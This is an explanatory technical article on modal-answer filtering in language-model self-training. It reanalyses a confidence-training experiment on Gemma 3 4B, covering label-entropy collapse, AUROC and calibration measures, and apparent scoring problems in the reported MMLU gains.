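# Modal-answer filtering in self-training data: what it does to the training targets, and what can replace it

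## What is modal-answer filtering, and why is it used?

Modal-answer filtering is a way of choosing training data for a language model that learns from its own outputs. A developer asks the model each question several times, finds the most common answer, and drops the question if that answer is wrong. The remaining questions, with the model's answers to them, become the training set. Developers use the filter because a model that trains on wrong answers may learn to give them. But the filter also removes most of the questions on which the model should learn to have low confidence, which is a problem if the developer wants to teach it how confident to be.

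### The self-training loop

The filter is one step in self-training, in which a model is trained on its own outputs. The loop begins with a set of items, each made up of a question and, where one exists, a gold answer (the reference answer used for marking).

The model then answers every item, writing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one answer per question. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so ten runs on one question can produce ten different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how often sampling departs from the most probable token.

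(Greedy decoding is a little less repeatable than this suggests. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, twice ran an unmodified copy of the open model Qwen3-8B greedily over the same 200 maths problems. With 64 requests in flight at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts flipped between right and wrong. With one request at a time, 4 still did.)

The next step is selection, in which the developer compares the samples with the gold answer or with one another and decides which to keep. Filters are part of this step, which the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate component between acquiring the data and optimising the model. The last step is fine-tuning, which is further training that makes a chosen text, called the target, more probable when the question appears. Many projects then repeat the process with the new model.

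In this kind of fine-tuning, the filter removes rejected samples before training, so the model learns nothing from them. In reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for each output, it still learns from samples that lose a vote because training makes them less likely, as Xu and colleagues point out.

### Three filters on four questions

The modal answer is the most common answer among several samples. People also call it the majority answer, though it can appear in well under half the samples. Finding it requires deciding which answers count as the same. Xu and colleagues group mathematically equivalent answers, so "1/2" and "0.5" are counted together.

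Sample accuracy is the percentage of an item's samples that match the gold answer. Agreement rate is the percentage that match the modal answer, right or wrong, so computing it doesn't require a gold answer. The literature uses "self-consistency" for both, even though sample accuracy is 0% and agreement rate is 100% when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

With those in hand, it is possible to separate three filters that are easy to mix up:

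- The **modal-answer filter** keeps an item only if its modal answer matches the gold answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, applied it to ten samples per question in a small confidence-training experiment on one model, Google's Gemma 3 4B.
- The **answer-level filter** drops individual wrong samples, and keeps the item as long as any right one is left.
- The **agreement filter** keeps an item if its agreement rate is high enough. It uses no gold answer.

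Here are all three on an invented set of four questions, with a threshold of 70% for the agreement filter.

| Question and gold answer | Ten samples | Sample accuracy | Agreement rate | Modal-answer filter | Answer-level filter | Agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? Paris | Paris ×10 | 100% | 100% | Keep | Keep 10 samples | Keep, as "Paris" |
| Year the Suez Canal opened? 1869 | 1869 ×4, 1859 ×3, 1871 ×3 | 40% | 40% | Keep | Keep 4 samples | Drop |
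| Element with atomic number 74? Tungsten | tantalum ×5, tungsten ×3, rhenium ×2 | 30% | 50% | Drop | Keep 3 samples | Drop |
| Capital of Australia? Canberra | Sydney ×9, Melbourne ×1 | 0% | 90% | Drop | Drop | Keep, as "Sydney" |

The tungsten and Canberra questions are wrong-majority items, meaning that their modal answers are wrong, so the modal-answer filter removes them entirely. For tungsten, it discards three correct answers along with the seven wrong ones, whereas the answer-level filter would have kept those three. The modal-answer filter is strictly harsher because an item with a correct modal answer always has at least one correct sample, so the answer-level filter keeps every item that the modal-answer filter keeps.

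The agreement filter does not fit that ordering. It discards the Suez Canal question, where the model was right but its answers were scattered, and keeps "Sydney", a wrong answer the model gave nine times out of ten. A label that the model produces and training treats as ground truth is called a pseudo-label.

Real pipelines don't always follow these distinctions exactly. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes an agreement filter that collects votes from several models trained from different random seeds and keeps an output only if it matches a set share of the votes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) selected the easiest third of 17,398 maths problems in two ways, by the base model's pass rate and by how often the majority answer occurred. Pass rate is the same measure as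 sample accuracy and requires gold answers, while the frequency of the majority answer is the agreement rate and can be computed without them.

### Where the parts came from

Filtered self-training is older than large language models. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2019) trained a speech recogniser on 100 hours of transcribed audio, used it to transcribe hundreds of hours more, and discarded pseudo-labels that looked broken or had low model confidence before training again. Their filtering used neither gold transcripts nor the kind of vote described above.

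Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the vote in March 2022, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, to get better answers from a model that had already been trained. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question, counted only the final answers, and chose the most common one. Formally, this is the answer *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the final answer of sample i and the term is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. They suspected that sound reasoning can take many forms but reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

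In that paper, weighting each vote by the model's own length-adjusted probability for the sample gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned its samples similar probabilities. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that those probabilities did not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones very well. The spread of answers across samples evidently held information that was missing from the probability of any one sample.

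In the same month, a different group published *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which checked answers against gold. They had the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J write one greedily decoded rationale per question. They kept the rationales that ended in the gold answer, fine-tuned the original model on those, and repeated the cycle until performance levelled off. With a single sample per question, the modal-answer filter and the answer-level filter are the same, so STaR is a precursor of both.

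On its own, the STaR loop trained on only 25.0% of the GSM8K data and 69.7% of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, because the questions the model failed gave it no training signal. Zelikman and colleagues observed that improvement ends once the model stops solving new questions. Their remedy, rationalization, was to show the model the right answer as a hint, ask for a rationale leading to it, and then train on that rationale as if there had been no hint. This raised the share of data used to 86.7% on CommonsenseQA but only to 28.7% on GSM8K. They also suggested in passing that a majority vote might replace gold answers on a dataset that has only questions.

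Huang, Gu and colleagues did roughly that in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (October 2022). They sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question from PaLM-540B, took the modal answer as a pseudo-label, and fine-tuned the model on every chain that reached it. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks. Their main procedure filtered the chains but kept every question, no matter how split the vote was. They added an agreement filter only for questions the model had generated itself, keeping just those with a highly confident answer.

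They acknowledged that the majority answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but argued that these errors should add little noise. On the GSM8K training questions, answers with a higher agreement rate were more often right, and wrong majorities tended to have little support. That is reassuring for PaLM-540B on GSM8K, but it would not help with the Canberra question, where the wrong answer has 90% support.

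The modal-answer filter takes the vote from one of these lines of work and the gold check from the other.

### The case for filtering

Fine-tuning measures how improbable the target text is under the model and adjusts the model to make it more probable, whether the text is correct ("Canberra") or wrong ("Sydney"). A wrong-majority item is arguably the worst training example, since the model already leans towards the error and training on it strengthens that tendency. Cacioli says the filter is meant to ensure that the training examples contain correct answers, and so avoid damage from training on incorrect content.

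Another decent reason to prefer the modal-answer filter to the gentler answer-level filter is that a single right answer may be luck. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question. A model that guesses at random ten times per question will pick the right option at least once on about 89% of questions, and the answer-level filter would keep all of them. The right option would be the modal answer on only about a fifth of questions. Zelikman and colleagues saw a similar problem when they sampled at higher temperatures to collect more training data. More of the samples reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. In the arithmetic task, the written working became meaningless.

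Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, measured how much harm wrong answers do by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the examples correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct and then began to level off, and the paper puts the threshold for reliably strong performance at 50%. A training set made up mostly of errors therefore does serious damage. The effect of a small share of errors is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract says that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, but the results section calls the effect of the same share insignificant. Two of the three authors also work at Invisible Technologies, which sells training data, so they have some interest in the conclusion that data quality is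 critical.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) partly supports this for reasoning. It fine-tuned the small model Gemma-2B on mixes of correct model-written solutions and deliberately flawed ones, and accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share rose from 25% to 100%. But in other runs, model-written solutions with wrong final answers improved a model's reasoning more than correct solutions written by people. The likely reason is that model-written text is closer to what the model would produce anyway, and much of the reasoning before the mistake may be sound. A wrong final answer is therefore only a rough guide to whether an example is useful for training.

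Even when accuracy is the only goal, filtering too much can also make the model worse. In the speech experiments, Kahn and colleagues got a 5.2% relative improvement in word error rate on clean audio by removing the worst 10% of pseudo-labels after a light first pass. On noisy audio, the best setting removed 60%. Filtering beyond those points made the remaining labels more accurate but the model worse, presumably because too little data was left to learn from.

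### When the target includes a confidence figure

Some training sets teach verbal confidence as well as the answer. Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in its output, such as "95%". A natural target is the question's sample accuracy. For the four questions in the table, that gives confidence targets of 100%, 40%, 30% and 0%, and the modal-answer filter removes the two lowest.

Label entropy puts a number on how spread out the targets are. If p(t) is the share of training examples that carry target t, then

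H = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

in bits. Four equally common targets give 2 bits, the two that survive the filter give 1 bit, and a single target repeated throughout gives 0. What counts is how common each target is, rather than how many different ones appear: if 99 examples in 100 carry "95%" and the last carries "5%", the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. Cacioli uses the term label-entropy collapse for a fall to near zero, where almost every example teaches the same confidence.

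Measuring a model's confidence after training takes at least two numbers. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be correct. The usual score, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Zero means perfect calibration. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins by default. A related measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between each confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given at 95% confidence scores 0.9025, while one given at 5% scores 0.0025.

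AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can score perfectly on either calibration error or AUROC and still score badly on the other. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and attaches "60%" to every one of them. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to argue for reporting AUROC alongside calibration error. If the same model instead stated 92% on every right answer and 91% on every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its calibration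 error would be about 32 percentage points.

Which metric matters more depends on the use. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) rates AUROC as the less useful of the two for deployment, since a good ranking does not make the stated confidence figures meaningful. That seems right for someone who has to act on a "70%". But AUROC is better for testing whether filtering has removed a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that states the same confidence for every answer scores 0.5, however well chosen that confidence is.

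## What happened when a confidence-training experiment used the filter?

The training failed when it used the filter. In April 2026, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how confident it was in its answers to trivia questions. After training on filtered data, the model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as chance. When Cacioli repeated the training without the filter, AUROC, a measure of this separation on which chance is 0.5, rose to 0.774.

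This seems to be the most direct published comparison of the two options, but it used only one model and one random seed. Its sole author, Cacioli, is an independent researcher in Melbourne and a registered clinical psychologist, and much of the method comes from psychology.

### How the experiment worked

Small language models tend to state very high confidence whatever the question. In an earlier study of seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, Cacioli found that on average 91.7% of their stated confidence figures were at the top of the scale. Two of the models never stated low confidence on any of more than 500 questions. Gemma 3 4B had a similar problem before training, with an AUROC of 0.554. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports similarly low AUROCs for other Gemma 3 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects: 0.498 for the 1B version, 0.505 for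 the 12B and 0.565 for the 27B.

Cacioli's idea was to turn the results of ten samples into a confidence figure and train the model to state it alongside a single answer, so that nobody would need ten samples once the model was in use. The procedure had five steps:

1. Gemma answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Cacioli counted how many of the ten answers matched the gold answer and turned the count into a confidence target, from 5% when none matched to 95% when all ten did.
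3. The modal-answer filter removed 893 items and kept 1,107.
4. Cacioli fine-tuned the model on the remaining items using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method freezes each original weight matrix W, learns two much thinner matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. It is cheap because B and A have far fewer entries than W.
5. The trained model answered 1,000 new TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence in each answer.

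As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same answers but shuffled the confidence targets across questions. If fine-tuning alone improved the model's confidence, this copy should improve too.

Cacioli pre-registered the first version of the experiment, recording the plan before seeing the results. The plan included a decision tree that specified which results would justify continuing and which would mean stopping.

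### The results with and without the filter

| Training | Items | AUROC | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| With the filter | 1,107 | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| Without the filter | 2,000 | 0.774 | 49.7% |

Under the decision tree, the result with the filter meant stopping. The fall from 0.554 to 0.509 is small, though, and the model's stated confidence was already close to guessing at the start. The filtered run failed to create a good confidence signal rather than destroying an existing one.

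The training targets explain the failure. In the full set, 963 items with ten right answers had a target of 95%, and 729 items with none had a target of 5%. The filter kept all of the first group and removed all of the second, so at least 87% of the remaining examples had a target of 95%. This concentration of targets, called label-entropy collapse, meant the model could do well in training by saying "95%" every time.

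The run without the filter was outside the pre-registered plan, and Cacioli calls it an exploratory rescue. It used all 2,000 items, including those with wrong modal answers and low confidence targets. The copy with shuffled targets reached an AUROC of only 0.501, so the confidence figures had to be matched to the right questions for fine-tuning to work.

The unfiltered run had more varied training examples, but it also had 81% more of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Training on a random 1,107 of the 2,000 items would have separated the two. Variety is the better explanation, since it is hard to see how 893 more examples with a target of 95% would have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

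### The trained model gave only two confidence figures

An AUROC of 0.774 might suggest a model that says "60%" when it is fairly unsure and "85%" when it is surer. Cacioli's model did nothing of the kind. It stated 95% confidence in 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% in 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right. Together these account for 992 of the 1,000 test questions. Rounded to whole answers, the counts are:

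| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 384 | 114 |
| 5% | 110 | 384 |

These four counts are enough to rebuild the AUROC. Pairing each of the 494 right answers with each of the 498 wrong ones gives 246,012 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 384 × 384 = 147,456 of them. In another 86,016 pairs, both answers have the same confidence, and each of these counts as half. So

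AUROC = (147,456 + 86,016 ÷ 2) ÷ 246,012 = 0.774

which is the published figure. The whole result comes from sorting answers into two piles. Sampling error on this many questions is about 0.03 either way, so luck in the choice of test questions can't explain a rise from 0.554.

The sorting is still useful. Someone who accepted only the answers marked 95% would keep about half of all the answers and be right 77% of the time, against 57% for the original model answering everything. But they would also reject 110 right answers.

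The two-bin result also passes the basic thresholds of Cacioli's screen for confidence signals. According to *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, a signal is invalid under this screen if the model is confident in at least 95% of its errors or unconfident in at least half of its right answers. Here the two rates were 23% and 22%, respectively.

Cacioli did not compute the calibration error, but it can be estimated from the two groups of answers. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so the stated confidence was off by about 17.6 percentage points on average. That is much better than an untrained model that gives 95% confidence every time and is right 57.2% of the time, which would be off by almost 38 points, but it is still too far off for anyone who needs to take "95%" literally. A developer could fix most of the error by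 replacing "5%" with "22%" and "95%" with "77%" wherever they appear. The AUROC would stay the same because the order of the answers would not change.

The model may have used only two figures because 84.6% of items in the full training set had a target of either 5% or 95%. Cacioli argues that, with so few cases in between, two-way sorting was the best solution to the training problem as posed. The way models produce numbers may also contribute. If a model gives "95" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%, greedy decoding prints "95" without showing that uncertainty.

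The lack of middle values ruined one of the planned analyses, a check of whether confidence ranked answers correctly within a bin. It also leaves unclear what the model learned. Cacioli points out that the model may have learned surface features of questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. For example, a model that learned to output "5%" whenever a question mentioned 1950s cricket could score quite well without using its uncertainty about the particular answer.

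### The filter did not protect accuracy

The filter was meant to keep the model from learning wrong answers, but accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points with it and by 7.5 without it. Items whose most common answer was wrong made up 45% of the unfiltered training set, and including them did no measurable extra harm.

The filtered run's loss of accuracy is the more surprising of the two, because every item in its training data had a correct modal answer. The obvious possible causes are things both runs shared, such as the fine-tuning settings or the new response format. The two runs could also have lost accuracy for different reasons and reached similar scores by coincidence, which a single seed cannot rule out. With 1,000 test questions, a protective effect of two or three points could easily go unnoticed, but the results do rule out that the filter prevented most of the loss.

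This seems to conflict with Ouyang and colleagues, who found serious damage when most of a training set was wrong. At least two differences could matter. The wrong answers in Cacioli's data came from the model itself, so training on them mostly repeated what it would have said anyway. They also came with low confidence targets. Learning to say "Sydney, 5%" is less harmful than learning to say "Sydney", especially if the reader takes the 5% into account.

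### The 0.999 score depends on the gold answers

Cacioli reports that "self-consistency" over ten samples predicts correctness on the test questions with an AUROC of 0.999. On this account, the trained model compresses a nearly perfect signal into a single answer and keeps about 77.5% of it (0.774 ÷ 0.999), a compression loss of 22.5%.

But this self-consistency is sample accuracy, the share of the ten samples that match the gold answer. It is then used to predict whether the model's answer matches the same gold answer, so the score was almost bound to be near perfect. The model's usual answer is almost certainly right if all ten samples are right and almost certainly wrong if none are, and these two cases covered 84.6% of items in the training data. Cacioli describes the signal as requiring ten passes through the model when it is in use. It also requires the gold answer, which would make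 a confidence estimate unnecessary.

Agreement rate is the version people can use in practice, but it can rank answers differently from sample accuracy, as the four invented questions about Paris, the Suez Canal, tungsten and Canberra show. The modal answer was right for the first two and wrong for the others. Sample accuracy was 100%, 40%, 30% and 0%, which ranks both right answers above both wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1. Agreement rate was 100%, 40%, 50% and 90%, which ranks the confident "Sydney" above the scattered but correct "1869" and lowers the AUROC to 0.5.

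Agreement is higher than that on real questions, but measured results are nowhere near 0.999. In the closest comparison, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) drew ten samples from the same Gemma model for each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions and measured how many matched the model's main answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, used two stronger models and compared each answer with three more samples. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models that write out long chains of reasoning, on 17 tasks.

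| Study | Model | Questions | Samples | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Stengel-Eskin | Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 10 | 0.713 |
| Wang and Stengel-Eskin | Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 10 | 0.808 |
| Wang and Stengel-Eskin | GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA (harder trivia) | 10 | 0.750 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash | TriviaQA | 3 extra | 0.765 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | TriviaQA | 3 extra | 0.790 |
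| Del and colleagues | Average of three | Maths | 8 | 0.794 |
| Del and colleagues | Average of three | Other STEM subjects | 8 | 0.755 |
| Del and colleagues | Average of three | Humanities | 8 | 0.713 |

Results are better on some individual tasks. Del and colleagues measured 0.90 on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Drawing many more samples doesn't seem to help much, however. Wang and Stengel-Eskin went up to 100 samples per question with the model Qwen3-8B and saw almost no further improvement.

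The obstacle is that models repeat some of their mistakes. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples matched the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same problem in 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Ding measured agreement, sample accuracy and the correctness of the majority answer separately. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

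Given these results, the compression loss of 22.5% means very little. The formula behind it is also misleading, because a coin toss would keep 50% of the signal. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the trained model kept 0.274 out of 0.499, or 55%. The 0.999 in the formula's denominator was also never available to a model in use.

The more realistic comparison is better for Cacioli's model. It scored 0.774 from a single answer, above the 0.713 that Wang and Stengel-Eskin got from ten samples of the untrained Gemma. In their tests, the probability that the untrained model gave to its own answer scored 0.790, with no extra samples. The two studies differ in temperature, in how they marked answers and in the answers themselves, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. But it is quite possible for training to beat agreement, because the training targets recorded which answers were right,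 and agreement lacks that information. This makes the method closer to ordinary supervised training on marked answers than to distillation of self-consistency, which is what Cacioli calls it.

Marking can also introduce errors. Meyer and colleagues first marked answers by matching them against TriviaQA's lists of accepted answers, then checked every apparent mistake by hand. Seven of these, across the two models, were right, including "Hazell" where the list had "James Hazell". One gold answer was wrong. If similar errors affected Cacioli's data, some right answers would have received targets of 5%, and the model would have been trained to report low confidence in them.

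### The jump on MMLU is probably a scoring problem

Cacioli also tested the trained model on 498 MMLU questions. Its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, although it had been trained on trivia questions and its accuracy on trivia had fallen. The copy trained on shuffled targets scored 56.1%.

For comparison, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives MMLU scores of 59.6% for the 4B model, 74.5% for the 12B and 78.6% for the 27B. The comparison is inexact because those scores are for pre-trained models, while Cacioli used an instruction-tuned one. Taken at face value, though, a short fine-tuning run on 2,000 trivia questions raised a 4B model's score above the 12B's and almost to the 27B's.

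Cacioli offers three explanations. Training may have made the model more cautious about committing to a wrong option, pushed it towards a concise format that left less room for reasoning errors, or linked high confidence with right answers so that it chose better ones. Any of these might recover some knowledge that the model had but failed to show, but none explains where a 4B model would get the knowledge of a 27B one.

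The scoring is a more likely cause. Cacioli used different parsers (the code that extracts the chosen option from the model's text) for the results being compared. The parsers could also read far more responses from the model with real targets (470 of the 498 questions) than from the shuffled copy (66).

The scoring seems to have excluded unreadable responses, because no whole number of questions out of 498 gives the published 77.4% or 56.1%, whereas 364 out of 470 and 37 out of 66 do. If so, the shuffled copy's "baseline" score comes from only 66 questions, which may not be typical, and has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Excluding unreadable responses can't explain the whole jump, since 364 out of 498 would still be 73.1%. The difference in parsers might explain the rest. Until someone scores the saved outputs with the same parser and denominator, the MMLU result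 should not count as evidence that confidence training improves accuracy.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The changed answers are a more serious problem for the main result. The 0.554 measures the original model's confidence in its original answers, while the 0.774 measures the trained model's confidence in its own, somewhat worse answers. If training made the model miss borderline questions it used to get right, its remaining right answers would be mostly on easy questions. They would then be easier to tell from wrong ones, even if the model knew no more about its own reliability. Cacioli acknowledges this problem.

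Accuracy fell by 7.5 points, or about 75 questions. If all 75 ended up among the wrong answers marked 5%, counting them as right instead would, by a rough calculation, lower the AUROC from 0.774 to about 0.70, which is still far above 0.554. The true effect could be larger, because 75 is only the net change and many more answers may have switched in both directions. To fix this, Cacioli proposes training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and add a confidence figure, so that only the confidence can change.

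A weaker objection is that the rerun was post hoc, because a researcher who tries enough variations after a failure will eventually find one that seems to work. But removing the filter was an obvious thing to try, there was a clear reason to expect it to help, and the improvement was large. Cacioli calls for a pre-registered repeat, which would settle the matter with little effort.

The experiment used a single seed, but Cacioli's next study gives some idea of how much results like this vary between seeds. *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, posted in May 2026, trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from four families. It based the confidence targets on the model's internal activity instead of counts of correct samples. Across six seeds each, the AUROC was 0.836 ± 0.011 for an 8B Llama model, 0.801 ± 0.022 for a 7B Qwen and 0.771 ± 0.017 for a 7B Mistral. If Gemma varies by a similar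 amount, a different seed would not close the 0.265 gap between the filtered and unfiltered runs.

That study supports the broader idea that fine-tuning can make stated confidence informative, but it does not report a new comparison with and without the modal-answer filter. No outside group seems to have repeated the original comparison. The closest independent evidence is an experiment in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Training Qwen3-8B's confidence only on correct responses narrowed the range of confidence figures it stated and weakened its calibration.

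## How does the filter collapse the label distribution?

The filter checks almost the same thing that the confidence target measures. An item's target depends on how many of its ten samples are right, and if the most common answer is wrong, at most five can be right. Removing items whose most common answer is wrong therefore removes the low targets too. In Cacioli's experiment, this left a training set in which most targets were 95% and every answer was right.

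### What the filter removed

Cacioli gives the number of items with ten correct samples, the number with none, and the number that passed the filter. The other counts follow by subtraction, because the modal answer is always correct in the first group and always wrong in the second.

| Right samples out of ten | Confidence target | Items before | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 963 | 963 | 0 |
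| 1 to 9 | 15% to 90% | 308 | 144 | 164 |
| 0 | 5% | 729 | 0 | 729 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 1,107 | 893 |

The filter kept about half of the 308 items in the middle. An item with six or more correct samples always passes. One with fewer than five passes only if the wrong samples disagree with one another, as in the invented Suez Canal question. The middle items that passed therefore tended to have higher targets.

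### How far the entropy fell

Cacioli doesn't report how the 308 middle items divide among their nine possible targets, so the published counts give only a range for the label entropy, H.

The range is lowest if all the middle items share one target. The three shares before filtering are then 0.4815, 0.3645 and 0.154, and

H = 0.508 + 0.531 + 0.416 ≈ 1.45 bits.

The entropy is highest if the middle items divide evenly among the nine targets. An even split adds 0.154 × log₂ 9, or 0.49 bits, for a total of 1.94 bits.

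After filtering, the 95% target has a share of 0.870 and the middle items have 0.130. The same calculation gives between 0.56 and 0.97 bits. The top of that range is slightly too high, because an item with one correct sample can pass only if all ten samples are different and the tie is broken in favor of the correct one.

Label entropy fell by about half or more. Cacioli describes the filtered targets as having "near-zero entropy", which is too strong because their entropy was still at least 0.56 bits.

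The entropy of answer correctness did fall to zero, though. Each training example also contains an answer, which is either right or wrong. Before filtering, 1,107 answers were right and 893 were wrong, which gives 0.99 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a two-way label. After filtering, all 1,107 remaining answers were right.

The entropy of a label limits what the model can learn, because a question cannot carry more information about its label than the label's entropy. Filtering roughly halved that limit for the confidence figure and left the model unable to learn from the examples what distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

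However, a high limit does not guarantee that the questions carry information about their targets. In Cacioli's control, shuffling the targets left their label entropy unchanged but removed any information the questions carried about them.

### Bunching, missing low targets and constant correctness

The filter bunched the targets at 95%, removed the 5% target, and made correctness constant across the training set. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

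Targets can bunch together without a filter. A developer who chose very easy questions would get mostly 95% targets, and one who chose very hard questions would get mostly 5% targets.

Low-confidence targets can also disappear without the remaining targets bunching together. A training set divided evenly among targets of 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% has no examples of low confidence, yet its label entropy is 2 bits, slightly more than Cacioli's unfiltered data could have had.

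Constant correctness is the easiest of the three to miss, because the confidence targets can be varied even when every answer is correct. Suppose a developer tried to repair Cacioli's filtered data by deleting all but 16 of the 963 items with a 95% target. If the other 144 items were split evenly among their nine targets, each of the ten targets would then have 16 items. The label entropy would be 3.3 bits, far more than in the unfiltered set, but all 160 answers would still be correct.

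Cacioli concludes from the experiment that "confidence training requires label entropy". Checking label entropy is a reasonable first step, but a developer should also check whether the set contains wrong answers and low targets. How much harm it does to lack either one is an open question. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a model that learned confidence only from right answers, but with widely spread targets, could still separate right answers from wrong ones.

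### Why the trained model gives one figure everywhere

The filtered set still has some variety, with more than half a bit of entropy and 144 items whose label is something other than "95%". Yet the trained model stated near-maximum confidence in 98.4% of its answers, up from 97.7% before training. Two steps turn a strong majority in the training data into near-unanimous output.

The first is the training loss. Fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, which charges the model −log₂ π(t) bits for an example with target t, where π(t) is the probability the model gave to that target. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, in which target t has share p(t). The average loss over the group is

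−Σₜ p(t) log₂ π(t),

and this is lowest when π(t) = p(t) for every target. In other words, the model does best by copying the shares in the training data. If it can't tell any of the filtered questions apart, it should give "95%" a probability of 87%.

Models do learn shares this way. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models from four families on text sampled from known mathematical distributions. The models became much better at producing outputs in the right proportions, including for kinds of distribution not in the training data.

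Greedy decoding is the other step, since it turns a probability of 87% for "95%" into "95%" every time.

The model can tell some questions apart, and a question that looks hard should shift the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, though, the model should print a figure other than "95%" only if the features of the question favour that figure by more than the advantage "95%" has over it in the filtered data. That advantage is 963 to 144, or 6.7 to 1, even if all the other items share a single target. If they divide evenly among nine targets, each has 16 items and the advantage over any one of them is 60 to 1.

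Without the filter, "95%" outnumbers "5%" by only 963 to 729, or 1.3 to 1, so fairly weak evidence that a question is hard is enough to change the output. The unfiltered model almost never used the middle of the scale because the nine middle targets averaged only about 34 items each. The model would print one of them only if the evidence favoured it over "95%" by 28 to 1 and over "5%" by 21 to 1.

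When targets are nearly constant, a model can get a low loss by ignoring the question and giving the most common figure. Cacioli puts the argument more simply, calling this the loss-minimising strategy, but a model that also memorises the exceptions gets a lower loss. This model was easily capable of memorising them. In the unfiltered experiment, the copies trained on real and shuffled targets both finished with a loss of about 0.11, and Cacioli concludes that they had memorised the two sets equally well. But a memorised exception helps with a new question only if the two have something in common, and 144 exceptions scattered over several targets offer little to generalise from.

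### What happens if some wrong-majority items stay

Cacioli compared keeping every wrong-majority item with keeping none. A developer could also keep some of them, and the effect on the training data shows why removing all of them is a special case.

Suppose a model's modal answer is right on 20 of 100 questions about chemical elements. If the developer keeps those 20 and a random tenth of the other 80, the training set has 28 questions about elements, and the modal answer is right on 71% of them. If the developer keeps none of the other 80, the modal answer is right on all 20 that remain.

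In general, let p be the true chance that the modal answer to some kind of question is right, and let q be the fraction of wrong-majority items that the developer keeps. The chance of being right in the training data is

p′ = p ÷ (p + q(1 − p)),

and dividing this by 1 − p′ gives

p′ ÷ (1 − p′) = (1/q) × p ÷ (1 − p).

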